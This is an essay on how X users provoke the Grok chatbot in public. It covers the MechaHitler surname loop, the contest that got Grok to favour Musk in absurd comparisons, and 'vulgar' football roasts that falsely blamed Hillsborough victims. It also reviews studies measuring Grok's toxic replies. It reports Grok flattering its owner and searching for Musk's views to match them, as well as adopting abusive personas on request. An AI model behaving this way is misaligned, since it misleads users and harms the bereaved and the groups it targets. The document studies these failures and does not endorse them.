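xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and hire a team to monitor its answers around the clock. These measures didn't prevent July's failure. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 but didn't disable the bot until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later.

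### The surname loop

The July replies caused a new problem after xAI had removed the old instructions. In a July 15 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said that when Grok 4 was asked "What is your surname?", it searched the internet because it doesn't have one. It found the viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler and gave that as its answer.

This can happen without a hostile thread or a user who wants trouble. Users had got the old model to use the name in public, people spread it in screenshots, jokes and news stories, and the new model found it there. Deleting the original posts couldn't prevent this, because xAI couldn't delete the copies. Any assistant with web search could also repeat the answer in a private chat, but the meme existed only because a bot had used the name in public.

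xAI described a related problem in the same statement. If a user asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. In both cases the model lacked an answer about itself and took one from the web.

xAI dealt with both problems by adding instructions to the prompt. Grok was not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. For questions about its own identity, it was to distrust outside sources and avoid searching, and xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction against searching. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, reproduces a version of the Grok 4 prompt with a further instruction to reject any vulgar or inappropriate replies by Grok in its search results. The identity rule can help only when the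 model recognizes that a question is about itself. Someone who asked Grok to sum up the week's news about AI could still have got the meme, since it was a legitimate part of that news.

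## Why do users provoke a bot in front of an audience?

People who provoke Grok on X get rewards that a private chat can't easily give them. Other users see the reply and may laugh at it or share it. The reply carries the company's name, which makes it more embarrassing. Anyone who likes it can copy the request and try for something worse. If the reply insults a football club or a celebrity, the person who wanted the insult didn't have to write it. All of these rewards appear in two episodes, from November 2025 and March 2026. It is harder to tell whether an audience makes people provoke bots more often.

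### What an audience changes

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to theater, in which people perform for whoever is present and relax backstage, where the audience can't see them. A private chat with an assistant is close to backstage, but a user who tags Grok under a popular post is on stage and may care more about the people reading the thread than about Grok's answer.

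Tagging a bot often makes little sense as a way to get information. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, claimed it was real and dared others to check it with Grok. The user then tagged Grok too, and it contradicted the claim. Users still tagged Grok 353 times under the video, and it answered 312 of those tags, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Some of these users had probably missed the first answer. Others may have wanted a different one, or wanted people to see them asking.

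In 2011, the researchers Alice Marwick and danah boyd studied how people on Twitter pictured their readers. Friends, employers and strangers all read the same post there, although most people behave differently with each group. Marwick and boyd called this "context collapse". A user who wants to shock some readers and stay presentable to the rest can ask a bot a mild question and let the shocking part appear under the bot's name.

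Psychologists have also studied trolling, or provoking people online for amusement. For *Trolls just want to have fun* (2014), Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus surveyed 1,215 people about their personalities and online commenting. Those who enjoyed trolling tended to score higher for psychopathy, for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and especially for sadism. The economics blog Econlib quotes the paper as finding that 5.6% of participants most enjoyed trolling, while 23.8% preferred debating. Writing later for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers added that trolls can play down the harm they do. Playing down the harm should be even easier when the immediate target is a machine.

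These results are self-reported and concern trolling other people. A chatbot is an odd target for cruelty, so sadism can explain a provocation only if the user expects the reply to hurt some human. It may explain asking for jokes about a stadium disaster, but it is a poor explanation for asking whether Elon Musk could beat Mike Tyson in a fight.

Other users can also copy a provocation on X, because the request that worked usually sits right above the reply. Tay's users had to post the "repeat after me" trick on 4chan before others there could use it. Some requests become formats that anyone can fill in, like the "Even Grok" jokes of early 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Even Grok' Trend Floods X as Users Worldwide Share Viral Jokes* describes how users tagged the bot with an obvious or provocative statement and often added the punchline "even Grok knows". Requests to undress people in photos also spread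 as a trend that winter, and Masnick and Bode (2026) recount on Techdirt that Musk joined in.

### November 2025: the contest to make Grok praise Musk

In mid-November 2025, the singer Billie Eilish called Musk a coward for not sharing more of his wealth. Some X users then posted pictures of Musk's and Eilish's physiques side by side, and one asked Grok who was fitter. Grok chose Musk. According to BroBible's *Grok Makes Ridiculous Claim That Elon Musk Is Fitter Than LeBron James*, another user saw that answer and asked how Musk compared with James, the basketball star. Grok said that James had more raw athleticism but that Musk "edges out in holistic fitness" because he worked 80 to 100 hours a week. The same user pressed for a definite choice, and Grok answered "Elon Musk". Someone else then asked Grok whether an NFL team should have drafted Musk or one of the quarterbacks Peyton Manning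 and Ryan Leaf in 1998.

Once people noticed that Grok nearly always picked Musk as the winner, they pushed it with increasingly pointed comparisons, as eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) reported. The fun lay in finding a contest that Musk could not possibly win, or would not want to. Salon's *Genius-level intellect* described the questions becoming vulgar and ludicrous. One reply credited Musk with the "potential to drink piss better than any human in history". 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* noted that people on several platforms found it funny and were "dunking on" both Musk and Grok.

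Press coverage probably drew more people into the game. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* covered the early examples, and Gizmodo added in a 3:40 p.m. update that asking Grok such questions had become "extremely popular" since the article came out. But the game was already spreading on X, so the article wasn't the only cause.

Users chose the contests, and Grok judged them and gave reasons. Some of the replies that Gizmodo and Daily Dot (2025) collected went well beyond the question.

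| What the user asked | What Grok added |
|---|---|
| Who is fitter, LeBron James or Musk? | A new definition of fitness that counts long working weeks |
| Who is smarter, Musk or Einstein? | The claim that building companies shows a "broader, applied" kind of smarts |
| Who would win a fight, Musk or Mike Tyson? | The idea that Musk would "hack the rules or deploy gadgets" |
| Who is the single greatest person in modern history? | Musk's name, which the question had not mentioned |
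| Would you wipe out Slovakia or disable Musk's brain? | A preference for wiping out Slovakia |

On November 20, Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting usually means writing input that gets a model to do something its makers tried to prevent, often by disguising the request. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* objected that many of the questions were straightforward, and that the change in Grok's answers roughly coincided with an update to Grok 4.1 a few days earlier. MobileSyrup (2025) pointed to the question about the greatest person, which could hardly have steered the bot toward Musk.

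Musk was right that many users wanted a ridiculous answer. By Thursday they were provoking the bot on purpose, even when they used ordinary words. But their questions don't explain why Grok kept favoring Musk. A user known as Roman Helmet Guy informally tested this by asking Grok about the theory that population decline caused the Roman Empire's collapse, attributing it once to Musk and once to Bill Gates. In the screenshots that Gizmodo described, Grok agreed with the theory when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Gates. This was only one pair of questions, and answers can vary between runs, but the question was reasonable and the only reported change was the name.

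The legal scholar Nate Persily had raised the same issue after Grok's antisemitic posts in July. According to a summary of The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), his bigger question was whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. In November both contributed. The bot already favored its owner, and users found increasingly silly ways to expose that bias.

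xAI appeared to be deleting the worst replies by then. It didn't answer Engadget's questions about why, beyond the line "Legacy Media Lies". The deletions gave users something else to do, and they began reposting screenshots for people who had missed the originals. According to Gizmodo's *11 Things Grok Says Elon Musk Does Better Than Anyone*, the bot then went offline entirely and was still down on Friday morning.

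### March 2026: "vulgar" roasts

Users made meaner requests in early March 2026. They had found that Grok would write abuse if they asked for something "vulgar". The posts that Harris (2026) reviewed in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* included racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Football fans then made the same kind of request about rival clubs.

In the best-documented request, on Saturday, March 7, an anonymous user asked Grok for a vulgar post about Liverpool and especially its fans, adding "don't forget about Hillsborough and heysel, don't hold back" (JOE, 2026). Hillsborough is the stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. At Heysel, in Brussels, 39 people died in 1985 after Liverpool supporters charged at opposing fans. Grok's reply blamed Liverpool's fans for Hillsborough, as police had at first. After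 the families campaigned for decades, new inquests in 2016 cleared the fans and found that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

The user had asked for an insult to the fans that mentioned Hillsborough alongside a disaster in which Liverpool fans really were at fault. That pairing pointed strongly toward the old lie that fans were to blame for Hillsborough too, but the request, as JOE quoted it, did not contain the lie. Grok added it. Social Media Today called the remarks offensive "but not actually misinformation" because they referred to real events. That is wrong about Hillsborough, since the remarks falsely blamed the fans for it. A chatbot can be vulgar about a club without making up who killed its supporters.

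Reports of the other posts are less clear about who chose the subject. Grok also made offensive remarks about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players, and about Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward who had died in a car crash the previous July. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts*, a user simply asked for a vulgar attack on Manchester United, and Grok brought up Munich. Sports Illustrated reported that users had set out to offend fans by referring to the tragedies. Both accounts could be true, since they may describe different requests, but none of these reports quotes the requests in full.

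No one has published the order of the requests, as BroBible did for the start of the Musk game. The best sign of copying is that a Celtic-branded account also used the phrase "don't hold back" when it asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers, Celtic's rivals in Glasgow. Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at the club's Ibrox stadium. The phrase is common enough that two people might use it independently, but both requests belonged to a trend that had been growing for days.

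Football supporters were taunting one another about the deaths at Hillsborough and Munich long before chatbots. Some fans sing about them so that the other end of the stadium can hear, and prosecutors in England have brought cases against people for it. Asking Grok for a taunt serves a similar purpose with less exposure, since the fan doesn't have to sing the words and can ask from an anonymous account. When other users complained, Grok described its Hillsborough post as an exaggerated answer to a request for "vulgar football banter", as Elliott also reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*.

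The posts reached people beyond the fans who enjoy that sort of thing, including Charlotte Hennessy, whose father, Jimmy, was one of the 97 people killed at Hillsborough. In *Hillsborough survivors 'appalled' by Grok AI posts*, by Humphries and Gaier, Hennessy told the BBC that the anonymous user had targeted bereaved families before and now had "the added extra" of being able to use Grok. She also said that somebody behind a phone or computer had thought of the request as entertainment. If the families saw the posts by accident, this is a severe case of context collapse. But a user who had already targeted them might have wanted them to see the posts, and in that case the research on sadism fits better than any theory about showing off to friends.

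Both clubs complained, the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and X removed them that Sunday. Harris noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, which may mean xAI had blocked certain wording.

Public requests for Grok to roast people continued. On August 29, 2026, Musk asked Grok to roast Billie Eilish's "hypocrisy" in criticizing capitalism, replying to a post in which she advertised a perfume. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026) reported that Musk found the first answer "boring" and told Grok to make it longer, wittier and "at least a little vulgar". The second version added a price for Eilish's house and a crude pun on the perfume, and Musk judged it "a little better". Musk has typed his own insults before, but using Grok also let him act as the audience, judging the roast and asking for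 another.

### Turning Grok on its owner

Users have also tried to get Grok to criticize Musk. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that when people asked Grok in January 2025 whether Musk was a good person, it answered no and gave reasons such as spreading misinformation. The appeal is that Musk can dismiss a newspaper's criticism as hostile, but it is awkward to do that with a product he owns and has promoted as truthful.

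Provoking Grok took very little effort in a case from November 2026. On Sunday, November 8, Musk replied to a white supremacist meme about "white guilt" in a way that played down the Atlantic slave trade. He tagged Grok to ask whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok rated them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok to confirm whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted the account's earlier posts, including a statement that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". In a follow-up, it added that Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before. Landymore (2026) reported the exchange the next day in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*.

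The question was leading, but Grok backed its answer with quotations that readers could look for on X. The user wanted an embarrassing answer and got one that may well have been accurate. It appeared under the name of Musk's own bot, in a conversation Musk had invited the bot into, and became a news story.

The exchange also shows that a person who tags a public bot has little control over what happens next. Musk got an answer that was useful to him, but once Grok was in the thread, anybody could ask it the next question.

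### Does tagging Grok protect the person who tags it?

Users who speak through Grok may avoid some of the anger that follows. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, tested a similar idea with corrections of false claims instead of provocations. He chose five topics on which fact-checkers had debunked a claim: election denial, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and mass shootings that people called staged. For each topic, he randomly picked ten replies in which a person corrected the claim directly and ten in which the person used Grok to correct it. He then checked whether anyone personally attacked the correcting user within 24 hours, for instance by insulting their intelligence. Criticism of the argument didn't count.

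Of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections, 36 (72%) drew at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok. The gap held in every topic and is far too large to be chance if the two groups were otherwise alike.

Caramancion observed replies that people had already chosen to post, so people who tag Grok could be calmer, or write less irritating replies, than people who write their own corrections. He counted a reply as a Grok correction even if it only asked Grok whether the claim was true, and a question is much less likely to anger an opponent than "you're lying". Angry users may also have insulted Grok's answer, which the study would not have counted as an attack on the person. The study is small, covers one platform and does not report that a second person checked the coding. With a sample of 50, it could easily have found no attacks even if the true rate were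 a few percent.

Caramancion does not claim that Grok prevents hostility or that people use it for protection. The result may not extend to provocation, since bystanders might forgive someone for asking about vaccines but not for asking for jokes about Hillsborough. The football case suggests that the bot gives users only partial cover. The headlines were mostly about Grok, and the user stayed anonymous, but Hennessy wanted people to focus on "an actual human behind that request".

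### Do people provoke private assistants just as much?

A serious alternative to the performance explanation is that people provoke private assistants just as often, for reasons that need no audience, and only the public attempts become known. A Nautilus article on trolls describes the psychologist John Suler's "online disinhibition effect", in which anonymity and invisibility loosen people's restraint. A private chat makes the user invisible to everyone except the company, so somebody curious about what a chatbot will say might try worse things there than they ever would on X.

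The Musk game gives some evidence against a purely private explanation. The user who asked about LeBron James was responding to Grok's verdict on Eilish, and later users were trying to outdo earlier questions. Those prompts depended on earlier ones being public. But this doesn't show that the public setting increased the total number of provocations, since some of the same people might otherwise have baited a private chatbot.

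The public and private versions of Grok also behaved differently, which makes them harder to compare. When a reporter for The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) asked the private version to compare Musk with James, it answered that James had "a significantly better physique". Anyone who tried the game there would have got a sensible reply and probably lost interest. So if xAI found fewer such questions in its private logs, the cause could be the bot's less entertaining answers rather than the lack of an audience.

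Screenshots make it even harder to separate private provocation from public provocation. Someone may provoke ChatGPT in private and post the result on X an hour later. That person is also performing for an audience, but a count of private provocations would include them with people who were merely curious.

A fair test would compare how the same people use the same bot in public and in private. Meta could run one in the countries where it is testing public replies on Threads, because users there can tag Meta AI in a thread or message it privately. It could check its logs to see whether users who ask for vulgar roasts in public also ask for them in private messages, and whether requests jump after a funny reply gets a lot of views. A jump in public requests alone would support the performance explanation. If private requests rose too, people would seem to be copying an idea they had seen,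 with or without an audience.

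## How often does provocation succeed, and who sees the result?

Nobody knows how often provocation succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts. The closest figure comes from Migliarini and colleagues, who found toxic language in 0.09% of the Grok replies they collected, which is probably an underestimate. Very few people see a typical Grok reply, toxic or not. In autumn 2025, half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

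### Three samples of Grok's replies

Three research teams sampled Grok's public replies in 2025. All three started with the replies and traced them back to the requests. Only one team checked the replies for toxic language.

| | Mei and colleagues | Bobek and colleagues | Migliarini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | August 15 to November 17 | March 7 to May 28 | March to early October |
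| Sample | 41,735 interactions in English | 169,137 requests with their replies, in many languages | 182,707 threads with about 1.1 million posts, in many languages |
| How they collected it | Up to 500 replies a day, spread over the hours to match Grok's traffic | Searches covering each minute of the period | Up to 300 threads every six hours in most months, about 150 in July |
| Reach of a Grok reply | Median of 20 views after 48 hours | Median of 44 views | Average of 38.8 likes |
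| Measure of abuse | None | 0.4% of requests were harassment | 0.09% of replies were toxic |

Samples of replies leave out the requests that Grok ignored, so Mei and colleagues separately counted all the posts on X that tagged Grok and all the replies it posted, hour by hour. The 62% answer rate comes from those counts. Nearly four in ten tags therefore got no reply, so any provocation in them would have failed. Some of those tags may not have been requests, though, because when someone replies in a thread, X can carry over the handles of the accounts already in it, including @grok.

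### What people ask Grok to do

Mei and colleagues read about 1,000 interactions closely and described ten roles that Grok plays for its users. They then had one of Google's Gemini models assign a single role to every interaction in the sample. On 99 test cases that two of the researchers had coded by hand, the model's labels matched theirs fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

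| Role | Share | What users treat Grok as |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | A source of answers to almost any question |
| Advocate | 19.4% | Support for their side of an argument |
| Adversary | 12.2% | An opponent to argue with |
| Truth Arbiter | 11.2% | A judge of disputed claims |
| Creative Partner | 7.4% | A collaborator on satire, stories and role-play |
| Platform Guardian | 5.3% | A defender of X against misinformation and abuse |
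| Stooge | 5.0% | A puppet of Musk or of the mainstream media |
| Platform Insider | 3.0% | An expert on X and its users |
| Research Subject | 1.4% | A curiosity, to question about its beliefs or feelings |
| Advisor | 0.6% | Somebody to ask for advice |

Advocate, Adversary and Truth Arbiter, which all involve a dispute, together make up 42.8% of the interactions. By contrast, people mostly use private chatbots for writing, learning and looking things up. Advice is also common in private chats but rare in these interactions.

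None of the ten roles is specific to provocation. The request for a condolence message in Snoop Dogg's voice would probably count as Creative Partner. Requests that seemed to test whether Grok would defer to Musk, such as asking if his jokes were funny, fall under Research Subject. Requests to scold somebody for hate speech, which Grok usually fulfilled, fall under Platform Guardian. A provocation could fall under any of these roles, and most of the interactions in them are harmless.

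Bobek and colleagues instead used a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, to label each request with one of nine purposes. Requests for information were the largest group at 36.6%, followed by verification at 17.8%, debate at 12.5% and humor at 9.9%. Harassment made up 0.4%, or roughly 700 requests in almost three months of sampling.

That label covers hostile, abusive or threatening language in the request, such as "How can you be this dumb?" But a provocation doesn't have to be hostile. Somebody who cheerfully asks for a vulgar joke about a stadium disaster might well end up under humor, where one of the examples is a user asking Grok for a roast. And somebody who swears at Grok out of frustration may not want an offensive answer. The labels are also imprecise, which makes them a weak basis for counting something as rare as harassment. When two research assistants checked 500 cases, the model's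 average balanced accuracy was 0.767, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Requests that look sincere may not be. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true". Using a language model, they classified 24.4% of the replies as rhetorical or containing no real question. In spot checks, they found people tagging the bot to mock the post's author. These users are performing for an audience but aren't necessarily trying to provoke Grok, since an ordinary answer serves their purpose.

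The available shares give only a very rough range for the success rate. Suppose every toxic reply, 0.09% of all replies, answered a provocation. If only the 0.4% of requests labeled harassment were provocations, more than one in five succeeded. If every humor request was also a provocation, provocations made up 10.3% of requests and fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. Neither definition is right, and the reply and request percentages come from different samples. The 0.09% figure covers all replies, most of which answered ordinary requests, so it is clearly not the chance that a provocation works.

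### Two routes to a toxic reply

Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores how closely a text resembles comments that people have rated as toxic. It flagged 366 replies, 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It flagged none as threats or as identity attacks, which are abuse aimed at people for things like their race or religion.

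Three members of the team then read all 366 cases to see what came before each reply. Grok rarely became toxic without prompting, and the toxic replies clustered around two patterns.

One form of provocation was asking the bot to adopt a persona, as in the Snoop Dogg case. The user doesn't have to swear or disguise what they want.

The other pattern was tone mirroring, in which Grok picks up a style from the conversation without being asked. In one thread, a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok. Grok swore several times while explaining that the heat was acting on the muscle proteins. Some of this mirroring may have come from an xAI instruction, since retired, to reflect a post's tone.

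The researchers give no count for either route, so it isn't clear which matters more. They found no case of Grok complying with a directly dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They consider Grok's safety training "shallow" because it guards against obviously harmful requests but not against the harm that an abusive character or a hostile tone can produce.

On their project page, Migliarini and colleagues go further and describe Grok as easy to trick. The successful requests needed no technical skill, but the researchers didn't measure how many equally simple requests failed, and the failures they describe suggest that many did.

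Grok usually responded to baiting with a joke or a change of subject. In one thread, a user wrote that they would like to see AI go on a three-day bender, and another asked Grok whether AI could drink. Grok replied that it had no body, then offered to simulate a hangover or analyze cocktail recipes.

In a nastier attempt, a user in a thread about Hitler's opinion of women called Grok an "unsouled machine" and asked how a character from a Japanese cartoon would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. This was close to a persona request, since it put an antisemitic idea into a children's story. Grok described the character bravely protecting her kingdom, then added that the phrase about Jews didn't fit the show and that she wouldn't deal with "conspiracy stuff". It didn't accept the premise, though it didn't call the question antisemitic. On July 8, with the old instructions back in its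 prompt, Grok accepted a similar premise and recommended Hitler.

Migliarini and colleagues conclude from reading threads that Grok "rarely confronts" trolling and consistently redirects it. They also had a Gemini model label trolling and Grok's response to it, but the paper doesn't report the totals, which could have been used to calculate how often baiting succeeds.

### Why 0.09% is too low

@GrokSet covers a seven-month period that includes July 8, 2025, when Grok mocked people with Jewish surnames all morning. Yet its detector found no identity attacks in the replies, most likely because of a combination of thin sampling, deleted posts and the way the detector works.

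In July, the team was adjusting its collection software and collected only about 150 threads every six hours. The threads in the dataset contain about two Grok replies each. If Grok was as busy in July as in the autumn, the sample held roughly one in every 230 of its replies. At that rate, it would on average have caught less than one of the 100 or so repetitions of a neo-Nazi trope that members of Congress complained about. Grok may have posted less in July, but even at a quarter of the autumn level, the sample would have caught only one or two.

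xAI then started deleting the posts that afternoon. Deletion is why the team treats its own figure as a lower bound, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose @GrokSet is missing 15% of replies, the share that Mei and colleagues could not find again, and that one in a hundred of the missing replies was toxic. The true rate would then be about 0.23%, two and a half times the published one. Nobody knows the real share of toxic replies among the deleted ones. Most of them probably disappeared for dull reasons, such as a user tidying up old posts.

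Even if the July replies had all been in the sample, the detector might have missed many of them. It gave each reply a general toxicity score between 0 and 1 and checked specific categories only if the score was above 0.9. "Adolf Hitler, no question" contains no abusive word, and neither does a calmly phrased suggestion that Jewish executives control what Hollywood puts in its films. A reply that passed 0.9 got only the first label that fit, and identity attack was the last specific category on the list, so an antisemitic insult full of swearing could have counted as obscene. The three people who read the flagged replies would presumably have noticed such mislabeling, and they describe identity attacks as virtually nonexistent.

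Detectors like this respond mainly to wording, so they can flag a true reply for being rude and miss a false one that is polite. One reply that Detoxify labeled an insult opened by calling the user a "dipshit", then gave a dated account of how the US Defense Department had taken down a web page about a Black general and restored it after a public outcry. The swearing is unpleasant, but anyone could check the details. Grok was courteous when it told users that Musk "edges out" LeBron James in holistic fitness. That reply came after the @GrokSet collection had ended, but the detector would almost certainly have passed it.

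A provocation can aim for a false or absurd reply as well as an offensive one, and a toxicity detector would miss a reply that is merely false. Nobody has a good estimate of how many false replies Grok posts. Wack and Warren describe a test by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers matched one another only 59.3% of the time, so a mismatch often meant that the claim was hard to judge. Wack and Warren also compared Grok's verdicts with those of a Perplexity model that searches the web. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with Grok on about 84% of the claims Grok had called true and 80% of those it had called false. In the remaining cases, at least one of the two bots must have been wrong.

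Readers would often have trouble catching a false answer, because only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

The detector has other gaps. It uses one model for English and another for six more languages, but neither covers Hindi or Arabic, which together accounted for 11.6% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected. It also can't judge images because it processes only text. The collection ended before the sexualized images of real people that led xAI to restrict Grok's image tools in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

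The 0.09% figure could be too high in some respects. Some flagged replies harmed nobody, because a user asked for swearing and got it. @GrokSet also leans heavily toward popular threads, with Grok's replies averaging 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. Popular threads may attract more provocation, in which case the rate across all of X would be lower. Still, the gaps that clearly affect the count (deletions, thin sampling in July, missing languages and a strict threshold) all lower it. So 0.09% is best read as a minimum for crude language, and it is almost no guide to how common polite lies are.

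### How many people see a reply?

Mei and colleagues collected Grok's replies shortly after it posted them and measured their engagement 48 hours later. The median reply had 20 views, but a few replies with far more views raised the average to 147. Three quarters had no likes, and 95.2% had no reposts.

The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views, so Grok often replied in widely seen threads without reaching most of their audience. This is partly because users tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most people had probably moved on. The users who tag Grok also tend to be far less prominent than those who start the threads, and half of them had 184 followers or fewer. Its answers are easier to miss because they are replies to replies.

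The earlier sample from Bobek and colleagues had similar results, with a median of 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. It covers other months and many languages, and its replies may have had longer to collect views, so the difference between 44 and 20 doesn't mean much. Grok answered in a median of 2.7 minutes, but users had waited about five hours to ask. The researchers suggest that Grok may be more a private resource than a public intervention, because its main reader is the person who tagged it.

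Only a few dozen people see a public bot's typical reply, which weakens the contrast with private assistants in those cases, although those people can include the person the reply is about.

### A few hundred a day

Based on published figures, Grok posted roughly 280 toxic replies a day in autumn 2025. Mei and colleagues counted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, or about 314,000 a day, and the estimate assumes that 0.09% of them were toxic.

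Combining these two figures gives only a rough estimate, because the hourly count covers all of X from mid-August to mid-November, while the toxicity rate comes from a sample of mostly popular threads between March and early October. The allowance for deleted posts above raises the estimate to about 710 a day. A safer estimate is that Grok probably posted at least a few hundred crude replies a day. False replies could easily be more common. If only one reply in a hundred contained a false claim, Grok would have posted more than 3,000 of them a day.

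Grok may be replying less often now. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reports that on March 12, 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers call Grok into a thread. Landymore's *Chopping Grok* reports the same restriction. By October, Wack and Warren were describing it as a limit that applies when demand is high. None of these sources gives a new count of replies, so the estimate can't be updated.

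If the 283 toxic replies spread like Grok's other replies, half of them would get 20 views or fewer, and only about 14 would be reposted. At the average of 147 views each, they would get about 42,000 views in total, roughly as many as a single opening post got in the same sample.

Toxic replies may spread differently from other replies, because people share things that shock or amuse them, and an obscene answer from a company's official bot is more likely to do that than a news summary. Migliarini and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence on how Grok's replies spread. In the threads they studied, Grok's replies got fewer likes, reposts, replies and bookmarks than people's replies, but more quotes, in which someone reposts a reply to their own followers with a comment. Grok's replies averaged 0.68 quotes and people's averaged 0.55. The difference is small enough that it could be due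 to chance, and it covers all of Grok's replies, not just the toxic ones. If the difference held up, it would matter because quoting puts a reply buried in a thread in front of a new audience.

Screenshots have the same effect, and none of the three studies counts them. When someone posts a screenshot of a Grok reply, the views go to that person's post. The original can have 20 views while the screenshot reaches millions, or it can be gone, as when users reposted the Musk comparisons that had disappeared from X.

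A user trying to provoke a bad reply also loses little by failing. Grok's deflection appears deep in a thread where hardly anyone sees it, and the user can try again with different wording. If an attempt succeeds, they share that one. With hundreds of crude replies a day, a new one would go viral about every five weeks even if only one in 10,000 did.

Few people therefore see the typical bad reply, and amplification depends on the rare ones that others copy and repost. None of the three teams tracked how many toxic replies spread this way.

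## Do public replies become scandals faster than private chats?

Public replies seem to reach the news sooner than private chats, but only by a day or two. In the eight failures compared below, the public ones mostly reached the press within two days, and the private ones within two to four. Grok undressing women in photos was an exception among the public failures, since reporters described it in May 2025 but the outcry came at the end of December.

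### How a reply reaches the headlines

Most of Grok's replies get a few dozen views, so a bad one usually spreads only after somebody quotes it or posts a screenshot and an account with a large following shares it. Reporters can then open the original reply, read the request above it and look for similar ones. Once they publish, officials and the people the reply insulted respond, and the operator deletes it.

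The football posts of March 2026 went through most of this in about a day. The best-documented request came on a Saturday. By Sunday afternoon, *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) had reported that both clubs had demanded the posts' removal, a Liverpool MP had condemned them and X was investigating. Because Grok's replies were public, Sky News could analyze them itself without a leak or help from the users who had asked for them. Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reported that X took the posts down later that Sunday.

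The company's response was harder to check than the posts. Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) said that the agency could not immediately verify the video in which Sky's reporter said X was investigating, and that X and xAI had not answered its request for comment.

A public bot can also prolong a scandal, because people ask it about the scandal and it answers in public. In July 2025, NPR quoted Grok responding to criticism with "truth ain't always comfy". Engadget reported that after the fix, Grok called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". In March 2026, Grok told users that X had removed the football posts, but Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* found that some were still up on the Monday.

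Readers can mistake these answers for company statements. In May 2025, when the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok about the undressing requests, it replied with an admission of "a gap in our safeguards" and a promise of a policy review. Newcombe noted in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that X had not yet answered a reporter's questions on the subject.

### What a private chat needs

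A user who gets a bad reply in a private chat has to decide to publish it, and some won't because the chat also shows what they asked. If they publish a screenshot, it can leave out earlier messages, and anyone can fake one in a few minutes. A share link is better evidence because it opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own website. But the link may not show standing instructions the user gave the assistant beforehand, and the user can withdraw it. A reporter can put the same question to the assistant, but its answers vary, so failing to get the bad reply again proves little.

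Some private failures have also become news, each supported by different evidence. In a long conversation in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper printed the transcript, and Microsoft capped the length of chats the next day. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a Michigan graduate student who was using it for homework to "please die". Anyone could read the exchange on Google's site through a share link, and Google told CBS News that it had acted to prevent similar replies.

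The third failure was an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that it praised plainly bad ideas. Platformer called it a "silent behind-the-scenes update". Other users could see the same behavior in their own chats, so nobody had to rely on a single screenshot. OpenAI later published a chronology, and TechCrunch reported on April 29, 2025, that the company was withdrawing the update.

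### Eight intervals

Each interval below starts from the earliest datable bad output or the change that caused it. Most figures in the news column are upper limits, because earlier reports may exist.

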